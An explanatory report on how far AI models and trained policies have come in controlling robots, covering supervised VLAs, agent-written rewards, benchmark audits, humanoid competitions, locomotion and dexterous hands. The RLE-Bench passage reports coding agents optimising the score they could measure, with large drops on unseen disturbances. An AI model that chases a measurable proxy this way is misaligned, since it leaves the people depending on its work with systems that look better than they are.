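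Every model did far better at LIBERO than it had alone when a trained VLA called MolmoAct proposed each movement for it to accept or change. But on the standard tasks, all of them did worse than MolmoAct did unsupervised, because they overrode good proposals. On three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed, the strongest models sometimes succeeded. Indirect control was therefore more reliable than direct control, but on familiar tasks much of that reliability came from the VLA. In Galbot's later tests with Astra, supervision outperformed both the model and the trained policy alone, which suggests that newer supervisors may do better.

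Results on a real four-legged robot were weaker. No model could steer it around a loop of office corridors, even though a trained controller handled the walking. In one trial, Grok 4.1 Fast sent the robot toward the target's reflection in a glass door, and the researchers had to stop the robot.

Language models have become more useful to people who program robots. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight employees with no expertise in robotics tried to program robot dogs to fetch a beach ball, and the team with access to Claude took about half as long as the team without it. Anthropic later found that newer models could do much of this work themselves. They still struggled to move the ball precisely, however, and the tests did not include developing the low-level controller that moves the legs. According to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building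 blocks*, an agent that writes robot programs from basic commands matched or beat human-written code on four of seven tasks.

Feedback accounts for much of the success of such programs. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI-written robot programs, describes a simulation experiment with ASPIRE, which did poorly in the tests covered in the previous section, where it could not revise its finished programs. Its average success on LIBERO-PRO rose from 14% to 62% once it could inspect images from before and after each action, rerun repaired programs and save useful code for later tasks.

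### Rewards and simulators built by AI

Reinforcement learning usually requires engineers to write a new scoring program for every task. Coding agents can now do some of this work on real robots. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave agents a few minutes of recordings of successful and failed attempts. The agents wrote programs to distinguish successes from failures, and people helped to refine the results. For putting a pin into a hole, the score combines the alignment in the camera image, the height of the gripper and an estimate of force. For threading a zip tie, the program checks two camera views, because a misleading angle could make a failure look like a success. The agents also wrote routines that put the objects back between attempts, a job that would otherwise require a person beside the robot.

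AI systems can also generate environments for robots to practice in. Li, Luo and colleagues report that one full run of Eurekaverse, an earlier system that does this, costs about $15 in language-model fees and takes around 24 hours on eight graphics chips. Most of that computing time goes into training control policies, because the system has to train a robot in an environment to find out whether the environment is useful. Making the code cheaper to generate therefore does little to reduce the computing time.

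*RLE-Bench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on a wider range of a robotics engineer's work, all in simulation. In one group of tasks, agents had four hours to design and train a VLA and could test it as they went. In 29 of 36 sessions, the final policy beat the first one the agent had tested. But the agents had largely learned to improve the score they could measure. When the final test included disturbances they had never seen, success was 19 percentage points below the last practice result on LIBERO and 41 points below on RoboTwin, another simulated benchmark. Several agents invented disturbances of their own for training, but none closed the gap.

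They were even weaker at designing machines. When Ma and colleagues asked for a wheeled base that could carry several types of robot arm, most designs passed the basic structural checks, but all nine models scored zero for stability with the arm their base supported worst. *RLE-Bench* includes Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which led the overall ranking, so newer models still make such mistakes.

Michael's most ambitious scenario, in which a frontier model builds a simulator accurate enough to replace real data, would need a different kind of progress. An AI system can fill a simulated kitchen with thousands of objects and still give a wet plate the wrong friction. Li, Luo and colleagues also say that researchers rarely measure whether success in simulation carries over to a real robot. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), a coding agent improved a four-legged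 robot's walking policy, but it also relied on an existing simulator, and part of its work was dealing with faults when that simulator started up.

Mistakes in judging whether a robot's attempt succeeded can mislead an AI researcher even when the simulator is accurate. Li, Luo and colleagues cite a test of 13 systems that use vision-language models to detect failed manipulation. The best system had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing. An agent that uses such a system to judge hundreds of programs may end up choosing one that fails but was marked as successful.

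### Learning from repeated attempts

An agent that saves what it learns from each attempt could improve a controller without a person's help. In *Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Galbot tried to measure this ability, which they call physical recursive self-improvement (RSI). The experiment involves less than the name suggests, because the language model itself never changes, only the code, tools and notes it saves.

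Six systems worked on 18 tasks from RoboDojo. Each system first tried every task three times without any saved work. It then had up to 17 rounds, with one attempt per round. After each attempt it received a score and the reason for any failure, and it could revise its files while the robot stayed still. The rounds stopped at the first success, which counted as a perfect score from then on. Li, Yu and colleagues describe the results with five measures, each from 0 to 1 in these results:

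- **First attempt:** the average score on the tries without saved work.
- **Efficiency:** how early the gains come. It is (m − q₀) / (q₁₇ − q₀), where q₀ is the first-attempt score, q₁₇ is the score in round 17, and m is the average score over rounds 1 to 16.
- **Success:** the average score from the round in which the system first reaches 90% of its best gain until the end.
- **Budget:** the average share of the permitted robot movement that remains unused on the tasks it solves.
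- **Improvement:** the share of tasks failed in round 1 that the system later solves.

| System | First attempt | Efficiency | Success | Budget | Improvement | Solved in round 1 | Solved by round 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 6 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 2 | 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 4 | 12 |
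| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 2 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0 | 1 |

The Improvement score is the share of tasks unsolved in round 1 that a model solved later, so the number solved in round 1 can be calculated from this score and the final total. Astra solved 15 of 18 tasks and had an Improvement score of 0.75, which means it solved 6 tasks in round 1 and 9 of the remaining 12 later. Opus 5.5 eventually solved more tasks than GPT-6.1 Sol, but it needed more robot movement.

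Astra solved 83% of tasks within 17 rounds, but a system with a fixed 10% chance of success on every attempt would solve the same share through repetition alone. To check whether Astra was learning, the team ran six tasks with a new arrangement of objects in every round. In rounds 4 to 6, Astra succeeded in 15 of 36 attempts with its full history, 5 when the team withheld only the scores and reasons for failure, and 3 with no history. Accurate feedback therefore seems essential, which makes unreliable judges a serious obstacle outside a benchmark.

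Some of what Astra learned carried over to new layouts. Using its saved files without further changes, it succeeded in 25 of 60 attempts on layouts it had not practiced. Files developed on a single layout worked in 14 of 16 attempts on that layout but in 27 of 60 on others, so part of the gain was specific to the practice scene. The main runs also used one fixed layout and random seed per task and stopped at the first success, so a task listed as solved in the table was completed only once, which does not show that Astra can do it reliably.

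Li, Yu and colleagues also looked for an observational scaling law, which links the known abilities of existing models to a new outcome without training new ones. The team grouped 17 public benchmarks into spatial reasoning, perception, coding and software tool use, then compared each system's rank on these abilities with its rank on the five measures. Spatial reasoning had a correlation of 0.94 with first-attempt scores, and perception had the same correlation with both Success and Improvement. No correlation for coding was above 0.37. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Astra on some coding benchmarks but solved one task, while Astra solved 15.

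With six systems, a rank correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings differ by a single swap of neighbors. A random ordering would match at least this closely 6 times in 720. But the team examined 20 pairs of abilities and measures, and if these were independent, at least one such match would appear by chance about 15% of the time. Four of the six systems are also OpenAI models, and stronger models tend to be better at many things at once, so better perception might cause faster improvement or merely accompany whatever does. GPT systems also had up to 30 minutes to revise their files each round, while Claude systems had 10.

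If the pattern holds, such a study can help predict how a new system will perform. After five rounds, the shape of Astra's learning curve predicted GPT-6.1 Sol's later scores with an average error of 0.019, while assuming no further gains gave an average error of 0.112. To find a cause, researchers would have to change one ability and leave the others unchanged. Berman and colleagues came close when they gave models a cursor for measuring distance. Mythos Preview's large gain with the cursor is better evidence than a correlation among six systems that judging positions limits robot control.

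### The time that physical trials take

Simulated attempts can run in parallel and faster than real time, whereas a real arm can attempt a task only as fast as it can move. In *ENPIRE*, three coding agents wrote controllers that push a T-shaped block into place. All three succeeded in simulation, and two reached a 95% success rate within about two hours. Two of the three failed on real robots, where friction and the block's movements varied between attempts.

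Xiao and colleagues then gave each agent its own robot and let the agents share their code. Going from one robot to eight cut the time to solve the block task from about five hours to two, so the task used about 16 robot-hours instead of 5. The time to learn pin insertion fell from over an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. With more agents, each agent spent more time reading the others' work and its robot stood idle for longer, while the use of language-model tokens rose faster than the number of robots.

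The resulting policies reached success rates of 99% on tasks such as pin insertion and cutting a zip tie, but the robot could retry eight times within a trial. If the attempts were independent, a policy that succeeded on only 40% to 45% of them would also reach 99%. Retrying is reasonable when a pin misses its hole, but it doesn't help if the first failure breaks the part.

For pin insertion, the agents had to achieve 50 successes in a row, which is enough to be 95% confident that the success rate is above 94%. The same confidence in a rate above 99% would require 299 straight successes, and in a rate above 99.9%, 2,995. If each trial lasted 114 seconds, the median for the charger task with the largest backbone, one robot would need nine and a half hours for 299 trials and four days for 2,995, not counting time to reset the objects. Eight robots could finish the longer test in about 12 hours,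 but the agent would have to repeat it after any change that might affect the controller's reliability.

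## What trained robots can do in laboratory and household tasks

Few developers publish test runs close to that long. Most demonstrations of trained robots are short, heavily edited videos of one robot doing one task in one place. Rodney Brooks told Scientific American that when people see a machine do one thing well, they wrongly assume it has a person's general competence. It is safer to judge progress by defining a task first and then looking for the robot that comes closest to doing all of it.

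### An audit of tasks

In their February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain defined 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation, with a standard for each. To pass the cable task, for example, a robot must connect at least three types of cable inside a desktop computer's case, and the computer must start and work normally. To pass the furniture task, it must build a piece it never trained on, taking at most four times as long as an average person. For every task, they looked for the best robot of any shape, leaving out robots that follow a script or need a person to steer them.

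They assessed reliability, speed relative to a person, cost and generalization, and they did not assume that a skill generalizes unless the developer had explicitly shown it. They then placed each task at one of five levels:

1. Early research stage: robots have done only fragments of the task.
2. Significant limits in lab: robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
3. Validated in lab: robots have most of the required abilities and are reasonably reliable in controlled settings.
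4. Pilot deployment: robots do the task in real workplaces, but in few places or with a narrow scope.
5. Production deployment: robots do the task commercially and have proven their economic value.

The table covers seven tasks that no robot was yet doing in full commercially. The levels are judgments based on published evidence, much of it from the companies that make the robots. Picking varied warehouse items, which Amazon's Vulcan robot does, reached the highest level.

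| Task | Level in February 2026 | Closest results | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect cables inside a PC case | Significant limits in lab | A robot inserted four types of rigid connector every time, at 27 seconds each | Work in a cramped case; no robot had tried the full task |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research stage | A robot positioned planks while a person drove the screws | Tools, screws, brackets and varied parts |
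| Insert small objects | Significant limits in lab | One robot threaded shoelaces with 83% success; another turned a key, about five times slower than a person | New keys, locks and other objects |
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | Robots grilled meat and made an omelet and a peanut butter sandwich | Pasta, salad, and learning a recipe from a few demonstrations |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Robots loaded a dishwasher, cleaned a pan and wiped counters | One robot that does the whole job |
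| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | A robot folded T-shirts and shorts with 95% success, and harder items such as jeans with 75% | Commercial use with the full range of clothes |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | A robot made beds and put items away in unfamiliar homes | Consistent success on the first try |

Laundry and tidying rank highest partly because they are the only household tasks in the audit with good evidence of generalization. One Physical Intelligence model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. Another, trained on data from about 104 homes, tidied unfamiliar rooms nearly as well as a comparison model that had trained in those rooms.

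Work published since February shows progress on some of the other tasks. The charger and pin-insertion tests described in the previous section are progress toward inserting cables and small objects, but neither took place in a cramped case. A robot from the startup Skild AI reportedly made a pancake and a pour-over coffee after a single video demonstration. That begins to address the requirement to learn new recipes, though neither item is among the meals in the audit.

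Companies also report higher reliability on tasks they specifically train their robots to do. In April 2026 Generalist claimed "production-level success rates" for its GEN-1 model on a wide range of skills, according to Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026). A 99% success rate on a task the company has prepared for would not raise the level of a task like furniture assembly, because the standard requires the robot to assemble an unfamiliar piece of furniture.

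### The Humanoid Olympics

A company that chooses its own task can pick one that suits its robot. Benjie Holson, a roboticist formerly at Google X and now at OpenAI, set the tasks himself in September 2025, when he published 15 everyday challenges with bronze, silver and gold medals. To win a medal, a team must send an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot doing the task autonomously, taking at most ten times as long as Holson did.

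In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, Holson picked tasks just beyond what the methods of the time could do. Robots were learning 10-to-30-second activities from hundreds of demonstrations, without touch sensing or force feedback at the wrist. He guessed from videos that they were precise to one to three centimeters. That is precise enough to fold a towel, but he thought spreading peanut butter would require force sensing and using a key would require better fingers.

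By January 2026, robots had completed 12 of the 15 tasks:

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Round-knob push door (IHMC Robotics) | Self-closing push door (unclaimed) | Self-closing pull door (Physical Intelligence) |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt (Physical Intelligence) | Turn a sock inside out (Physical Intelligence) | Hang a dress shirt (unclaimed) |
| Tools | Clean a window (Physical Intelligence) | Make a peanut butter sandwich (Physical Intelligence) | Use a key (Physical Intelligence) |
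| Fingertips | Roll matched socks (Sunday Robotics) | Use a dog waste bag (Physical Intelligence) | Peel an orange by hand (unclaimed) |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter (Physical Intelligence) | Wash peanut butter off the gripper (Physical Intelligence) | Wash a greasy pan (Physical Intelligence) |

Physical Intelligence announced its ten in December 2025, three and a half months after the challenge began. Holson had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more. The company took a VLA it had pretrained on many robot tasks and trained it further on each challenge, usually with less than nine hours of new data. The robots had two-fingered grippers and no force sensors. Holson explained in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that the policy can judge force from the images of a camera near the fingers, which can show how far rubber fingertips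 bend or a knife presses into bread.

In Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), the robot succeeded 52% of the time, averaged 72% task progress, and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every task. If every success counts as 100% progress, the failed attempts completed about 42% of the task on average, since 0.52 × 100 + 0.48 × 42 is about 72.

A team needs only one good video to win a medal, and at a 52% success rate it has a 95% chance of at least one success in four attempts. A medal therefore shows that a robot can do a task, but the success rate is a better measure of its reliability. The company did not try to maximize reliability, however, and described the work as a side effort.

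To find out how much robot pretraining helped, the company trained an ordinary vision-language model on the same tasks. That model never succeeded and averaged 9% progress. Robot pretraining was evidently essential with so little data per task, but it may matter less when there is much more. Skild AI cites research in which policies trained from scratch matched pretrained ones once they had enough demonstrations that covered the task well.

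Some of the medal tasks were easier than Holson's originals. He wanted the robot to take a keyring dropped into its hand and use the right key without putting the ring down. Physical Intelligence's robot instead picked up a key from a table and turned it around using both grippers. Holson still lists a one-handed version as unclaimed. The company's robot also peeled an orange, but it used a metal tool, which broke the rules, so the company did not count this as a success. Scientific American's total of 11 tasks probably includes the orange. According to Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics*, the Chinese company Star Motion Era claims its robot peeled one without a tool in 1 minute 47 seconds. This is weak evidence because there is no success rate and Holson has not confirmed the result.

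### The harder second list

In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Holson set 15 new challenges in January 2026. Catching a thrown egg, hammering a nail flush with the wood and throwing a yo-yo all require fast movement, which nothing on the first list did. Other challenges require a robot to control an object inside its hand, such as turning to page 67 of a paperback or sorting five playing cards while keeping them hidden. In the full-body event, a robot has to carry a coffee table through a door with a person, take out the trash, or get into a car and buckle its seat belt. Another challenge is to clean up a large ketchup spill without leaving residue, which Holson included because some readers had complained that the first round's robots waved a sponge around without really cleaning.

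Around the start of September 2026, more than seven months later, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of the 15. Humanoids at the Beijing games in August set sprint records but struggled to hammer nails, according to Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress* (2026). The lack of solutions could be partly due to few attempts, because a company gains little by spending weeks on yo-yo data, and labs rarely announce failures. But one company solved most of the first list in half the time, so the second list probably does require abilities that current robots lack.

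### Tasks learned from one demonstration

A household robot would be expensive to teach if every new skill required eight hours of recordings. Two companies claimed in August 2026 that one demonstration can be enough. They use in-context learning, which means the demonstration goes into the model's input, like an example in a chatbot's prompt, and the network's parameters stay the same.

Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes tests in which a model attempted ten tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, after one demonstration of each. The demonstrations lasted 3 to 12 seconds and included images and the movements of a robot or hand-held grippers. The average success rate was 59%, rising to 83% after ten training steps on five minutes of data per task. Generalist acknowledges that the tasks are short and simple and that skills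 learned from one demonstration are more brittle than those learned through further training.

It is unclear how new the tasks were to the model. Generalist did not deliberately include them in the pretraining data, but it also did not choose them for being absent from that data, which covers nearly 1.9 million scenes. The company compares this kind of learning to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". A home robot would also benefit from it if the owner's task resembled something in the data.

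Skild AI makes the stronger claim that its model can learn tasks lasting up to ten minutes that never appeared in its training data. *Introducing S1* describes a robot that potted a plant after one video of a person doing it. The robot started work 11 minutes after the team began recording the video. The company also trained two versions of the model on the same 100,000 hours of data, one instructed by video and the other by text. On unfamiliar tasks, the video version completed 66% of steps and the text version 9%. On familiar tasks, the video version did worse than the text version when both were trained on only 1,000 hours of data, and did better only with more data.

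The 66% is an average per step, and people fixed failures so that the team could grade the remaining steps. If a task had ten steps and any failure ended it, a robot with that rate would finish fewer than 2% of attempts on its own. Skild AI's videos show that the robot can complete long tasks, but the per-step rate does not show how often it does. Further training still gave better results. A text-instructed model matched the single-video result after about 380 demonstrations of the new tasks and reached 86% after 2,000.

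Both companies chose their own tasks and graded their own robots. The same caution applies to π0.7, a Physical Intelligence model from April 2026. In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, the company claims that, with plain-language coaching from a person, the model can perform tasks it never trained on.

Outside tests are rare because someone has to supply the robots, run each trial and put the objects back afterward. RoboArena spreads this work among volunteers, who compare two policies at a time. The results produce Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, as the newsletter It Can Think explains in *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*. Its later article *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams signed up to evaluate policies but often left their assigned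 trials unfinished. Even an accurate ranking shows only which policies are better than others. A buyer would also need to know how often the best one succeeds in an unfamiliar home.

### How errors add up in long tasks

The first section gave the odds of finishing a 20-step job. In general, a robot that completes each of n steps with probability p completes the whole task with probability pⁿ, if failures are independent and any one of them ends the task:

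| Success per step | Whole task, 10 steps | Whole task, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 95%, but the robot repairs nine in ten failures | 95% | 61% |

The last row shows how much the assumption about failures matters. A robot that fails 5% of steps but repairs 90% of those failures has an effective failure rate of 0.5% per step. If it repaired about 98% of them, it could reach a 90% success rate on a 100-step task without getting any better at the individual steps.

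There is good evidence that robots can repair some mistakes. In tests by Jia and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra did far better when it could watch and correct its work than when it relied on a fixed program. Robots running trained policies can also recover. Generalist's robot used its other hand to remove a toy brick stuck to its fingertips, and Skild AI's retried failed steps while assembling a skateboard wheel it had never trained on. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often robots repair their mistakes. An hour-long uncut video of Figure's humanoid sorting packages is more informative. Rivière and Denain report that the robot was about 95% accurate, with occasional struggles but no prolonged failures.

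DYNA Robotics reports a much longer run, in which its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. If one bad fold had ended the run, the robot would have had about a 0.6% chance of getting through 850 napkins. The robot could keep going because a badly folded napkin does not affect the next one. The run is strong evidence that the robot can work all day without getting stuck, but weaker evidence that it could assemble a wardrobe, where a panel put in backward can spoil every later step.

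Repair also requires the robot to notice the failure in time, and even the best failure detector in the previous section was far from reliable. Some mistakes are permanent. A robot can pick up a dropped towel, but it cannot undo breaking an egg or overcooking pasta, which is one reason cooking ranks so low in the audit.

### Remembering what is already done

A robot on a long job also has to remember what it has done. If it forgets that it has salted the cooking water, it may salt it again, because the water looks the same either way. Language models remember by keeping earlier text in their input, but a robot's sensors can produce up to a terabyte of data a day, according to Understanding AI, so developers have to compress it.

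GEN-1.5 has 30 seconds of memory, and a demonstration takes up part of that. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence introduced a system with separate short-term and long-term memory for tasks of more than ten minutes. Its memory can cover up to 15 minutes because it turns earlier observations into text. For a robot that takes four to ten times as long as a person, 15 minutes covers only what a person does in about one and a half to four minutes. The two tasks that Holson calls long, taking out the trash and cooking an egg, each take a person up to five minutes, while rebuilding an engine takes hours.

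A short memory matters less when a robot can see what remains to be done, such as which dishes are still in the sink. Figure also connects its robots to an OpenAI model that helps them track their progress. Theophile Gervet, president of the startup Genesis AI, wants robotics companies to concentrate on skills lasting five to ten minutes and expects general AI companies to solve longer-term planning. Astra's strong results on the RoboMME memory benchmark give his view some support. Understanding AI doubts that planning can be separated so neatly from physical skills, because people often change their plans based on what they discover as they work. Someone who finds a stripped screw while taking an engine apart may have to reorder all the remaining steps.

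### When slowness matters less than unfamiliar objects

Rivière and Denain found that robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people, but they consider generalization the greater obstacle. A robot that works 20 hours a day, seven days a week, works three and a half times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week, so it can take three and a half times as long on each task and still match that person's weekly output. If it takes ten times as long, it does about a third as much. Even that may be acceptable in a home. If a robot takes half an hour to fold the laundry while its owner is out, the owner still saves the time they would have spent folding it.

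Some tasks require speed. A slow robot cannot catch an egg or flip a pancake before it burns, and on a production line it may hold up everyone after it. But for folding, tidying and cleaning, owners mainly need a robot that still works after they buy new pans or a different duvet, since few people would retrain a robot after every purchase.

Robots may adapt more easily to a new room than to changes in the task itself. Pete Florence, Generalist's chief executive, told Understanding AI that a change of background is basically a solved problem for his company. A harder case, he said, would be a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zipper and is then given a backpack with buckles. Rivière and Denain similarly note that Physical Intelligence has shown its robots cleaning in unfamiliar homes, but not with different amounts of dried food on the plates or a nearly full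 dishwasher.

Skild AI measured part of this difficulty by changing the scene in stages. Its model, which takes instructions from video, still worked well when objects were in different places than in the demonstration, and even when the team replaced them with others that served the same purpose. Its success rate fell significantly only when the new layout forced the robot to do half of its actions with the opposite arm. Replacing a zipper with a buckle also requires a different sequence of movements. Holson estimates that each step toward generalization takes about ten times as much data, which turns days of recording into weeks or months. If learning from one demonstration works as well in ordinary homes as in the companies' tests, an owner could avoid much of that recording by showing the robot how the buckle opens.

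## Measurements of legs, hands and touch

A household robot that can learn how a buckle opens also needs fingers that can open it and a body that lasts through the day. Legs, hands and power supplies have improved at very different rates. Legs have improved fastest, and language models contributed little to their progress.

### How a robot learns to walk

Engineers now train most walking policies by reinforcement learning in a physics simulator. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, describe a fast version from Amazon that runs on a single graphics card of the kind gamers buy:

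1. The simulator runs thousands of copies of a humanoid at once, on flat and rough ground.
2. Every ten seconds, each copy receives a new target speed and direction. A fifth of the time the target is zero, so the robot also learns to stand still.
3. The policy chooses a target angle for every joint, and simulated motors drive the joints toward those angles.
4. A program scores the result with fewer than ten rules. The robot earns points for matching the target speed and staying up, and loses points for leaning, crossing its feet or moving jerkily.
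5. The attempt ends after 20 seconds, or as soon as anything other than a foot touches the ground.

After 15 minutes of training, the policies could make simulated humanoids walk, and the team ran them on two real humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1.

No simulator matches a real robot exactly, so engineers give each simulated copy of the robot slightly different physics, a technique called domain randomization. For a 33-kilogram G1, *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) lists friction coefficients from 0.3 to 1.0 and a torso up to 1 kilogram lighter or 3 kilograms heavier than normal. Every five seconds, a simulated push changes the robot's speed by up to half a meter per second. *Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2025) also varies the strength of the motors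 and the delay before they respond. A policy that keeps the robot upright in all these conditions cannot depend on exact values for any of them, so it has a good chance of working on the real robot too.

Robots can get a huge amount of practice in simulation. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ran 4,096 simulated copies at once, then moved the trained policy to a real humanoid with no further training. Even if the copies ran at normal speed, together they would get about 68 hours of practice every minute.

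This method suits walking for several reasons. The floor barely changes when a foot lands on it, so the simulator mostly needs an accurate model of the robot's own body, which its maker knows well. Small errors are also easy to correct, because a policy that sends 50 commands a second can adjust about 25 times during a half-second step. And a program can easily measure speed and balance, so the same few scoring rules work on almost any floor.

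Better motors also mattered. Sangbae Kim of MIT, who pioneered springy electric motors for legged robots, told Quanta Magazine that researchers had tried reinforcement learning before, but robots with conventional motors broke whenever the policy made a mistake. Springy motors absorb impacts, and they became cheaper and more widely available over the past decade.

Fast progress in walking is therefore weak evidence that gains in digital AI carry over to robots. The policy in *Multi-Gait Learning* has hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, so it probably has fewer than a million parameters, while even small VLA backbones have billions. Robots would probably walk about as well without chatbots, although walking did benefit from the same graphics chips and from general advances in training neural networks.

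### The 100-meter record

Tiangong Ultra, the robot sprinter mentioned in the first section, ran 100 meters in 8.86 seconds in a semifinal at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing on August 25 (Baptista, Wang and Diviggiano, *China's humanoid robot beats Bolt's 100m record with 8.86-second run*, 2026). It won the final the next day in 8.64 seconds (ABC News, *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly*, 2026). Usain Bolt's human record is 9.58 seconds.

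The same model won in 2025 with an official time of 21.50 seconds. The organizers multiplied the times of fully autonomous robots by 0.8 to reward teams that did not steer by remote control, according to People's Daily Online's *初の人型ロボット「100メートル走優勝者」誕生* (2025). Tiangong Ultra's actual time must have been about 26.9 seconds, so its speed roughly tripled in a year.

Neither Baptista and colleagues nor ABC News mentions such an adjustment in 2026. If one applied, the winning run took 10.8 seconds, slower than Bolt. An adjustment seems unlikely, because a rival robot, Honor's Lightning, reportedly reached 14.5 meters per second in a test run, and Bolt's top speed was a little over 12.

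Much of the gain came from new hardware. Tiangong Ultra was built specifically for track events, and its developer told Global Times that it had better joints, a lighter frame and better control software than the year before. Lightning's makers lengthened its legs by 10 centimeters before the games, according to The Indian Express' *Faster than Usain Bolt* (2026). No published test separates the contributions of legs and software.

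The sprinting robots were also bad at stopping. Tiangong Ultra ended its semifinal by hitting a thick mat beyond the finish line, and a small fire broke out in its torso. A robot in the other semifinal came apart during the race. After the final, staff carried almost all the robots away on stretchers.

### Stairs, loads and falls

A flat, empty track is similar to the simulated ground where robots train, but buildings have stairs, doors and clutter. Humanoids can now climb stairs quickly. In *FastStair* (2026), a full-size humanoid climbed 33 steps at the Canton Tower in China in 12 seconds. The robot in *Explicit Stair Geometry Conditioning for Robust Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) also climbed a 33-step outdoor staircase after training only in simulation.

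One successful climb is little evidence of reliability. At 95% confidence, it is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 9% per step. A robot in daily use would need to do far better. If it climbed 150 steps a day, even one fall per 1,000 steps would mean a fall about once a week. When Quanta Magazine asked Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics in March 2026 whether the company's humanoid could handle any set of stairs or any doorway, he answered, "Not reliably." Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, said much the same of that company's Atlas.

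Carrying a load changes a robot's balance. In *HULK* (2026), a humanoid carried up to 12.25 kilograms, about half the weight of a 25-kilogram bag of cement. It also held a fridge of up to 7 kilograms against its torso and pulled a cart of up to 300 kilograms. The cart's wheels bore its weight, so if rolling resistance was 2% of that weight, the robot had to pull about as hard as it would to lift 6 kilograms.

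Robots can carry heavier loads, but less reliably. In simulated tests on difficult terrain, the policy in *TACT-ful* (2026) succeeded 50% of the time with 15 kilograms at the pelvis and about 37% with 20 kilograms. The team suggests that the heavier load was near the limit of what the policy was trained on. If so, training with heavier loads might help, as long as the motors are strong enough.

Getting up after a fall is harder to simulate than walking because the whole body hits the ground in unpredictable ways. In *TeleGate* (2026), an operator's movements guided a real G1 through 36 motions, each lasting 20 seconds. The robot completed 35, failing only one of the six fall recoveries, where the simulator was least accurate. The team blames differences between simulated and real contact, but one failure is too few to establish a rate.

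### Why the method works less well for hands

This contact problem arises constantly with hands. A walking robot usually touches a fairly rigid surface with two feet of known shape, while a hand touches objects of unknown weight and friction at several points. The outcome depends on whether each point sticks or slips. The object may also bend, and the fingers often hide it from the camera.

Opening a door combines the two problems, since the robot has to turn a handle while keeping its balance. In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, Xue, He and colleagues (2025) trained a policy called DoorMan for this task entirely in simulation. Early in training, a robot that grabs the handle without knowing how to turn it strains its motors and may fall over. This lowers its score, so it learns to leave the handle alone. To prevent this, the researchers saved the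 state of the simulation whenever a robot reached a new stage of the task and started some later attempts from there. A robot could then practice turning the handle without first having to find and grasp it.

The team trained a "teacher" policy that received the exact position of the door and the contact forces on the hands, which only a simulator can supply in full. A second policy, the student, learned to copy the teacher from ordinary camera images and joint readings, then practiced on its own. In simulation, the success rate on the three types of door was between 5% and 20% when the scenery looked the same throughout training, and between 81% and 86% when training included the full range of textures and lighting.

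DoorMan succeeded 83% of the time on real doors it had never seen. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that DoorMan took 15.4 seconds on average and that its policy ran on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card rather than on the robot. DoorMan's success shows that simulation can teach a robot to handle contact, but DoorMan's team had to write separate scoring rules for approaching, opening and passing through a door, as well as a program that generates varied doors. None of this would teach a robot to open a jar, whereas the scoring rules for walking work in almost any building. Coding agents that write such rules, like those in the *ENPIRE* experiments, may reduce the work each new task requires.

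The best-known attempt to train fingers this way is OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). A conventional program worked out which face to turn, and a neural network moved the fingers of a humanlike hand. The network trained on about 13,000 years (114 million hours) of simulated experience, more than 400 times the size of the GEN-0 dataset. The simulated physics became more varied as the network improved. The hand then solved the cube 60% of the time when the scramble took 15 turns to undo, and 20% of the time for the hardest scrambles, which took 26. If failures were independent, these rates would imply about 97% and 94% success per turn. The method produced finger skill in 2019, but only with one object and with far too many drops for practical work.

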